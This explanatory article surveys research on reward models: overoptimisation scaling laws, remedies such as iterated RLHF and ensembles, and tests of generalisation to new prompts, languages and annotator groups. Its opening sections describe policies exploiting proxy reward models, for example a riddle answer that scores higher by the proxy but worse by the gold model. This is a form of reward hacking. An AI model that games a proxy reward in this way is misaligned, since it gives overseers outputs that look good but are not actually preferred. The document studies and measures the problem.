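In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They labelled pairs of responses with this "gold" model's preferences and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

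Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The average gold score R, set to zero at the start, closely followed these formulas:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d (a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains from optimisation and b measures how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that gain. Both depend on the reward model. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. Choosing from 10 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.4, so d is 1.18 and R is 0.90. R peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, d is 3.16 and R falls to 1.16, even though the proxy's score is higher than it was with 1,400.

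These numbers are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the data to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

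Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise, optimisation partly selects responses whose scores the noise happens to raise. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but under their assumptions about the noise it never falls. They attribute actual falls mainly to responses outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

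On a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the proxy chooses from more responses. In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do, and the experiment cannot measure such errors in the gold model's account of human preferences.

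### Later revisions to the curves

Quality can also rise and then fall when a model is optimised without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't establish its exact equation.

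Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, then

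gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 0.01 and there are 30,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4. In this theory, a KL divergence above 6.4 then cannot raise the limit further, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm to 8.7 and the limit to 4.2σ. More data therefore justifies more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic curves are hardly distinguishable for this proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M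 when the labels were noise-free. Growth remained slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The theory assumes independent rewards, so comparisons provide no information about responses that nobody compared, even though scoring such responses is the main purpose of a reward model. The experiment increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The rule may therefore partly describe the benefit of more varied prompts. It has not yet been tested with human judges or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

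### What the remedies achieve

The KL penalty is the standard defence. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that a stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early, but did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Distance is also a crude measure of risk, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour.

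Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the Atari work, people, or a program with access to the game score, compared clips of the agent's latest play, so a trick could lose its reward soon after it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues chose these clips at random because choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed had brought no improvement.

The curves for reinforcement learning offer a prediction of how much this should help. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each, then

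R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

Four rounds would add 1.39 b d to the gold score and eight would add 2.08 b d. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Fresh comparisons leave a unchanged, so they don't reduce the part of the error that comes from noise.

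Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the annotators and judged the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive for policies that restarted from the original model and used reward models trained on newer comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores still moved apart at high KL divergence, which was only partly visible in the average scores.

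Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it gave the final reward model four times as much data as the first. But using only the newest comparisons also beat a single round with the same amount of data, which shows that fresh responses help in their own right. Restarting each round of policy training from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a newer reward model.

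Ensembles use several reward models at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents them as an alternative to training ever larger reward models. The policy can optimise the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest, so that an error in one model's score matters less. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging their scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score did much better and came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons. An ensemble does little to correct errors that all its models share, because if every model scores apologies too highly, for example, even the lowest score will be too high.

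Some recent methods update the reward model during policy training without new annotations. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at every step through self-supervised training on a group of the current policy's responses to each prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which change during training even when the text of a response stays the same. These methods can keep a reward model up to date with the policy, but only human judgments can show whether people like a kind of response that no annotator has seen.

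## Prompts the annotators were never given

A reward model also has to score answers to prompts that no annotator was given, even while the language model is being trained. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model, then used it for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels.

The same response can be right for one prompt and wrong for another, so a reward model has to learn which responses suit which prompts. If it has only learned what a good response usually looks like, it may do well on many new prompts but fail on those where that kind of response is wrong.

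### Where prompts come from

A project with no users yet can ask its annotators to write prompts. OpenAI asked its contractors for three kinds: any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied overall; an instruction followed by several worked examples; and tasks based on the plans people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. Annotators who write prompts this way leave out whatever they don't think to ask, and they have no real need for the answers.

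Early customers have real needs, but they aren't typical of later users. OpenAI also told its contractors to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, so InstructGPT's comparisons contain little evidence about how to answer such prompts.

Chat logs cover a wider range of people. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the test prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs gathered with users' consent. They then filtered about 3,000 promising prompts from all their sources down to 1,865. For the safety questions, which came from an existing dataset, they were deliberately cautious in areas where users might disagree about what a model should do. This makes the answers easier to mark, but it removes the cases where a reward model is most likely to fail some users.

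Developers can also build prompts from existing benchmarks. This is cheap and the answers are often easy to check, but the resulting prompts favour tasks with checkable answers. A language model may also have been trained on the questions, in which case they are new only to the annotators.

### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

InstructGPT gives an early measure of how much the source of prompts can matter. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks with written instructions, built largely from academic datasets, which favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the customer prompts in the dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

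Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the largest version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, then compared both with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

This experiment compares policies, not reward models. Nobody trained a reward model on FLAN's prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurately one would predict choices on customers' prompts. Besides its prompts, InstructGPT had the advantage of answers written by contractors and reinforcement learning from their preferences. A version of GPT-3 trained on the contractors' answers without reinforcement learning also beat the FLAN model in about 70% of comparisons and the T0 model in about 73%, so most of the gap appeared before the reward model was involved.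 The contractors' answers differed from the public datasets in style as well as subject, so the prompts can't explain the whole gap.

The test prompts came from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts, which makes the test stricter than a random split. The results also changed little on prompts written for the original GPT-3, which were rarely phrased as instructions.

### RewardBench 2

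The first RewardBench, from 2024, became the most widely used test of reward models. It reused prompts from existing evaluations, which made it hard to tell whether a high score reflected general skill or familiarity. For the second version, Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty common evaluations to rule out overlap. The prompts fall into six areas:

- factual accuracy;
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u";
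- mathematics;
- safety, including when to refuse;
- focus, which means staying on the subject of the request;
- ties, where several answers are equally good, as when a user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

In all areas of RewardBench 2 except ties, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. This fall may not be due to unseen prompts, because the new format could produce most of it and Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks. Guessing gets 50% with two responses and 25% with four. If a reward model ranks the good response above any given bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the good response above all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). Depending on how the errors cluster, the figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

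Scores on the two benchmarks agreed fairly closely for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models. This difference is a better sign of overfitting to the old prompts, because it suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

The new scores do predict well how reward models perform in one practical use, choosing the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A model's benchmark score correlated with its average result at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

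The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a version of Tulu 3, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on their tests. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but most of those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average to about 60.

One of the two exceptions concerns prompts. When the team trained a reward model only on the Skywork dataset and then ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the Tulu collection, the policy did significantly worse. The datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the change in prompts may not fully explain the result. It does show that a reward model's good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy when its training prompts don't match those used for reinforcement learning. The other exception had an even larger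 effect. Policies improved little when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

### New tasks, languages and levels of difficulty

A reward model's ability to judge a new kind of task comes partly from the language model it was built on. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than reward models ten times as large built on Llama. The choice of training comparisons made no consistent difference in mathematics, but it mattered more in other areas. The Skywork data helped with safety and focus, the Tulu data helped with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every starting model.

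*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* suggests that this is because explicit reward models generalise through the language model's internal representations. If the language model represents good proofs in similar ways, learning to prefer one good proof raises the scores of others. If it doesn't, comparisons from other tasks do little to help the reward model score proofs.

The form of the reward model may also matter. Wang and colleagues trained a scoring model and a generative one on the same comparisons. The scoring model was more accurate on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but the generative model was more accurate on the first RewardBench. Since RewardBench differs from that dataset in both prompts and responses, it is unclear from this experiment which difference favoured the generative model.

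There is less evidence about new languages. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its training data, but this is also a result about a policy rather than a reward model. Malik and colleagues list a multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, but they report that its prompts are neither human-written nor unseen. LeVine and colleagues also tested unfamiliar languages by translating posts, but only on one task.

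*Cheems* (2025) tested reward models in Chinese. It had 26 open reward models choose the best of 32 responses, then compared the results with the models' scores on several benchmarks. In one test, people judged responses to 87 Chinese instructions from outside the *Cheems* benchmark. Scores on that benchmark, which human annotators had labelled, predicted the results better than RewardBench scores did, for both Chinese and English tasks. Versions of the benchmark that GPT-4o had labelled predicted them less well. This supports using human judgements in a multilingual test, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it moves from English to Chinese.

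Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones matters because annotators may be unable to judge the hard ones. A clean test would train a reward model on easy problems alone, then check it on hard problems whose answers are known. Simply comparing results on easy and hard problems can mislead. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers, which are reward models trained on whether solutions are correct instead of on people's preferences. Using one verifier to choose among eight solutions written by a small language model raised accuracy from 54.0% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of fairly easy word problems, and from 7.7% to 12.4% on the much harder OlympiadBench.

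The gain on the hard problems is far smaller in points but larger in proportion (61% against 38%). A verifier can't choose a correct solution when none of the eight is correct, which must happen often on OlympiadBench. These figures therefore don't show whether the verifier judges hard problems less accurately.

### When a new prompt changes the right answer

*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, is a benchmark in which each test case has four responses, each right for a different prompt. Most benchmarks judge each response against only one prompt. *RMGAP* started with 5,551 prompts from existing benchmarks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Removing duplicates, non-English prompts and prompts that assigned the language model a role left 3,371 candidates for the 1,097 test cases.

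For each case, language models wrote four responses in different styles. The styles varied on five-level scales of formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two responses had to differ by at least eight levels in total. Another language model read all four and wrote a prompt to suit each one, describing a situation or need without naming the style. Language models then paraphrased each prompt twice, which gave twelve prompts per case and 13,164 altogether.

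Two language models reviewed the responses and prompts, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers checked mathematical answers and ran code automatically, so that responses to reasoning tasks would differ in style but not in correctness. They also inspected a random fifth of the cases by hand.

One case asks what armed robbery is. The first response is a terse, formal definition, and its prompt comes from somebody preparing legal documents. The second is long and casual, and its prompt comes from somebody who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

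| Prompt | Formal definition | Casual explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety workshop | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The model ranks the two responses correctly for the legal documents and incorrectly for the workshop. Changing the prompt narrowed the gap between their scores by 0.7, but the gap had to fall below zero for the ranking to change. If the model generally scores formal writing higher, the prompt's effect has to be larger than that advantage to reverse the ranking.

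The researchers tested 24 reward models and reported three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the right response beats a wrong one. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right response beats all three wrong ones. Consistency is the share of prompts for which the model ranks all four responses in the same order under the original wording and both paraphrases. A general-purpose Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked the four responses together, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.16% and was far more consistent.

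The large model ranked the responses in the same order for only 16% of prompts, against 58% for the Skywork model. Some of that instability may come from the order of the responses rather than the prompts, because the researchers shuffled the four responses before each ranking. The large model's size helped less than one might expect, since a 7-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" or "no" on whether each response was good reached 43.8%. *RMGAP* doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because these generative judges were general chat models following written instructions, while Wang and colleagues' generative model had been trained on comparisons.

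Most of the dedicated reward models were least accurate on reasoning, perhaps because proofs and code leave less room for differences of style. The benchmark is also artificial, because a language model wrote each prompt to make a particular response "right", and no user chose that response. People might not always agree with these labels, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfect predictor of human choices would score.

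### Telling insensitivity from generalisation

A reward model that mostly ignores the prompt will look robust to new prompts if its developer checks only for a fall in accuracy. Suppose its score depends only on how clear and detailed a response is, and people choose the clearer and more detailed response 65% of the time. Its accuracy will be 65% on the training prompts and on any new prompts where people prefer such responses equally often.

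A reward model can score quite well without the prompt. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reward models trained to predict which of two exam-style questions about a passage is harder. Accuracy was 70.7% with the passage and 63.7% without it, so about two thirds of the improvement over guessing needed only the questions. The labels were synthetic, and the proportion could be quite different for people's preferences.

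Xu and colleagues' results show, however, that deleting the prompt is not a sufficient test. They gave their verifiers solutions with the right question, with no question, or with a question belonging to another solution. The table gives the average accuracy of the solutions each verifier chose on four sets of mathematics problems.

| | Small verifier, 16 solutions | Larger verifier, 8 solutions |
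|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Right question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the verifiers mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people suppose. But a mathematical solution often repeats the problem's numbers and aims, so a verifier may infer much of the question from the solution. Giving the larger verifier the wrong question also eliminated its entire benefit, which couldn't happen if its scores didn't depend on the question. Deleting the prompt shows whether it adds information beyond the response, while swapping it shows whether the model detects a mismatch.

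Swapping prompts needs a control, because some prompts may raise the score of any response. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. When *Poolwise* replaced every response with the same polite sentence thanking the user for the question, the original prompt gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time. The earlier result therefore came from the match between prompt and response.

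Differences between three paraphrases of the prompts accounted for at most 5% of the variation in these models' scores. The models responded strongly to a change of subject but hardly at all to a change of wording, as generalisation requires. However, their sensitivity to subject could be fragile. Leaving out the end-of-text marker greatly weakened it in four of the five models that use one.

Even this test is too easy to be conclusive, because recognising that a response is relevant is much easier than judging which relevant response a particular request calls for. A response about tax advice obviously doesn't answer a request for a bear story. The Skywork model that nearly topped *RMGAP* gave 99% of responses in *Poolwise* their highest score when they were paired with their own prompt, but it chose the right response only 49% of the time in *RMGAP*, where all four were on the subject.

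*RMGAP* exposes insensitivity to the prompt because each response is right for one of the four prompts. A model that ignored the prompt would choose the same response every time and be right for one prompt in four. Its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%, since every comparison it got right under one prompt would be wrong under another, but its consistency would be perfect. The first two rows below follow from this arithmetic, and the rest are measured.

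| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Scores at random | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Two implicit models trained with DPO | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four | 70% | 49% | 16% |

The DPO models were about as consistent as the Skywork model, so a test that used only paraphrases would rate them about equally robust. Their accuracy shows that much of this consistency came from ranking the responses similarly whatever the user wanted. A convincing test of generalisation therefore needs both new wordings that should leave the ranking unchanged and new requests that should reverse it.

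### Comparing scores across prompts

Adding the same amount to the scores of all of a prompt's responses changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor ordinary accuracy. That amount matters when developers use a reward model to filter a large dataset, keeping the highest-scoring responses across thousands of prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, repeating this for six reward models. The kept responses had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73.

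The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the drops were 0.10 and 0.22. The part of the score that all responses to a prompt share therefore contains useful information.

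Training on people's ratings can improve this part of the score. In one experiment, a small reward model learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between responses to the same prompt, while an otherwise identical model learned only the differences. The second model was slightly more accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower. A developer who chose between the models by that accuracy would pick the worse one for filtering data.

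A reward model trained on one set of prompts may still score responses to other prompts too high or too low. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. For five of the six reward models, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% of responses in HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different prompts, responses and raters. In a further test, all 17 released reward models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although human ratings showed no clear difference. For 10 of them, the gap was clearly larger than in the human ratings. With those models, a single cut-off would reject more good answers to long questions than to short ones.

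## Users whose judgements were never collected

Almost no users of a finished system supplied judgements to train its reward model. Developers can test how well the model predicts such people's preferences by keeping some annotators' comparisons out of training. The result depends on where those annotators come from, and in the most cited test, they came from the same small team as the training annotators.

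### InstructGPT's held-out annotators

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups, and tested the models on the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn, using three training runs each time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by contractors in the group left out.

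The drop of 2.8 points is small, since the models kept seven eighths of their improvement over guessing when tested on new people. If they had mainly learned the quirks of the thirty or so contractors in the training groups, they would have done much worse on the other eight.

However, the eight contractors came through the same two hiring channels as the rest, passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. The test therefore measures sampling error among screened contractors but does not measure distribution shift. If the screening had turned away everyone who likes blunt answers, no split of the remaining forty could have revealed it.

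Ouyang and colleagues' other check avoids one of these limits. Annotators who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They came from the same vendors as the original contractors but took no screening test, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time against 72.6%). But they judged the policy's responses, not the reward model's predictions. The comparison was also one-sided, since the original contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree that a response that follows an instruction is better than one that ignores it.

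A test with a more varied group of people gave lower accuracy. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons from 1,113 participants in the international PRISM dataset. The model predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 other participants. The gap between this and InstructGPT's 69.6% could come from the people, the prompts, the responses or the amount of data, since all four differ. Participants were split at random within each demographic group, so the test participants again resembled those in the training set. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and over 65% were white.

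### Whose survey answers do reward models match?

Another approach is to treat the reward model as if it were answering an opinion poll. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models a survey question together with each of its possible answers, and converted the scores into a distribution of opinion:

P(answer c | question q) = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

The sum runs over all possible answers c′. Yang then measured how far this distribution was from the answers people gave, and rescaled the result so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible match.

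Overall agreement with PRISM's participants varied widely by model, from 0.732 to 0.930. Yang also used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, to rank 60 demographic groups by how closely each model matched them. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs. They were most similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.8), and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

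People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked best. People earning under $30,000 and those who gave their political party as "Other" also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Adding text to the prompt to steer a model towards a particular group did not overcome these differences.

Reward models learn to compare full responses to a user's request, so their scores for bare survey options such as "somewhat agree" may have little to do with how they would score real responses. The survey scores are therefore weak evidence that reward models serve less-educated southerners best. Verhoeven and colleagues, whom the next section covers, also found poor predictions for less-educated annotators.

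The conversion into a distribution can also give a higher alignment score to a reward model that doesn't distinguish between the answers. Take a yes-or-no question that 60% of a group answers with "yes". A model that scores both answers equally produces a 50–50 split, which is 10 percentage points off and earns an alignment of 0.90. A model that scores "yes" 3 points higher produces a 95–5 split and earns only 0.65, even though it favours the majority's answer. If the seven models mostly produced fairly even distributions, the groups whose opinions were most evenly divided would rank best for all of them, which could explain some of the similarity between the rankings.

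Many training labels now come from language models, and studies of these models as annotators found less regular patterns. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks. Where a model agreed significantly more with one demographic group than another, its chance of agreeing with either was still between 46% and 55%, and the group it agreed with more changed with the dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' moderation decisions with those of ten groups. Model profiles built from three datasets were consistently nearest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the nearest groups varied from model to model.

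### Tests across countries and languages

A more direct test is to check a reward model trained on one population against the choices of another. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with two public reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, using PRISM participants from seven countries. For each country, each model was tested, trained further on other participants from that country, and tested again. The table gives the accuracy before and after this extra training.

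| Country | OpenAssistant, before | OpenAssistant, after | Tulu 3, before | Tulu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
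| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

Both models did little better than guessing on the Mexican participants, and Tulu 3 was 17 points more accurate on the Canadians. Training on a country's own data raised the OpenAssistant model's average by 3.6 points and Tulu 3's by only 0.3. If national preferences were the main obstacle, this training should have helped both models. The weaker model may just have needed training on conversations like PRISM's, from any country. Training it on Canadians' data and testing it on Chileans' would have distinguished between these explanations, but the table doesn't include this test.

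Oh and colleagues also looked at the comparisons on which the original OpenAssistant model disagreed with the participant, which made up about 41% of the total. After the extra training, the model got an average of 27% of these right, so the training corrected errors on about 11% of all comparisons. Overall accuracy rose by less than 4 percentage points, so the training must also have introduced new errors on nearly 8% of all comparisons. Much of what the model learned from a participant's compatriots was evidently wrong for that participant.

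The figures for single countries are unreliable. A country needed only 21 participants to qualify, and about 15% of them went into the test set, so some rows may be based on only three or four people. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they were the majority populations, so there is no baseline for how well the two models predict the judgements of the people they might be expected to suit. All the conversations were in English, including those with Chileans, Mexicans and Israelis.

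In the same study, the original OpenAssistant model's scores for answers to international opinion questions matched Mexican opinion slightly better than Canadian opinion (84.0 against 82.9 out of 100). But the model was 9 points less accurate at predicting Mexicans' real choices between responses than Canadians'. At least in this case, agreement with a country's survey answers did not indicate how well the model predicted the preferences of people there.

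Tests of reward models in other languages often translate the text but keep the original users' judgements. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English posts and replies from three Reddit forums, then tested them on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Accuracy was between 57% and 68%. The preferences in the test still came from users of the English forums, so even a score of 100% would not show that a model could predict what Korean speakers prefer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested reward models on knowledge of several cultural domains and found that they did better in English and Chinese than in Thai and Vietnamese.

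A reward model's low accuracy on people in another country can also come from the kind of preference being tested. If the model is already close to chance on that kind of preference in English, it has little accuracy to lose on users elsewhere. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences between pieces of creative and other subjective writing in English and Chinese. The models that output only a score averaged 52.7% across the two languages, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The best of the models that wrote out their judgements reached 64.5% in Chinese.

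### Age, politics and expertise

Age may matter more than traits that usually get more attention, such as politics and ethnicity. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) had people compare chatbots in conversation and ranked them separately for each demographic group. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better among older people. The InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were mostly young, so dividing them into five groups was very unlikely to reveal such a difference.

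These results concern whole chatbots, and nobody in the study trained a reward model on young people's feedback and tested it on old people's. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) is slightly closer to such a test, because it trained separate language models on different groups' feedback. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. The ratings affected only the quality being rated, so women's ratings of toxicity did not change a model's emotional awareness. Groups' preferences can therefore affect a model, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a reward model trained on one group would mispredict another group's preferences.

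*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of experts and people hired from the general public on the same 209 pairs of responses to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, tables, mathematics and other subjects. The experts were highly educated staff with several rounds of training in annotation. Both groups could prefer either response or call the two equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other called the two equal. A reward model trained on the public's verdicts would seldom reverse the experts' preferences, but it might miss distinctions that they consider important or learn some that they consider spurious.

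### Differences between groups and within them

Two countries can have clearly different values even though people in each disagree among themselves about nearly everything. Let z be 1 if a person picks response A and 0 otherwise, and let g be the person's group. The variation in people's choices then has two parts:

Var(z) = Var(E[z | g]) + E[Var(z | g)]

The total variance in people's choices is the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within a group. If two countries are the same size, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other pick A, the total variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.24 lies within the countries and 0.01 between them, so country accounts for 4% of the variation.

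Yet 41 independent questions like this one could tell us which country a person came from about 90% of the time, if we checked which country's majority the person sided with more often. Agarwal and colleagues found similar predictability in real surveys. A simple classifier given the answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe identified the right country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. National patterns of values can therefore be distinctive across many answers even when people within each country disagree a great deal on any one question.

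In the imaginary case, a reward model given each person's country would be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the shares were instead 80% and 60%, most people in both countries would pick A, and knowing the country would not change any predictions. The model would choose A for everybody and be right 80% of the time in the first country and 60% in the second, entirely because people in the second country disagree more among themselves.

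The same could be true of the gap between Canadians and Mexicans in Oh and colleagues' results. Checking this would require knowing how often Mexicans agree with each other on the same comparisons, and PRISM is of little use here because its participants wrote their own prompts. Agreement could be measured if several people judged the same comparisons, as in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which surveyed people in five countries.

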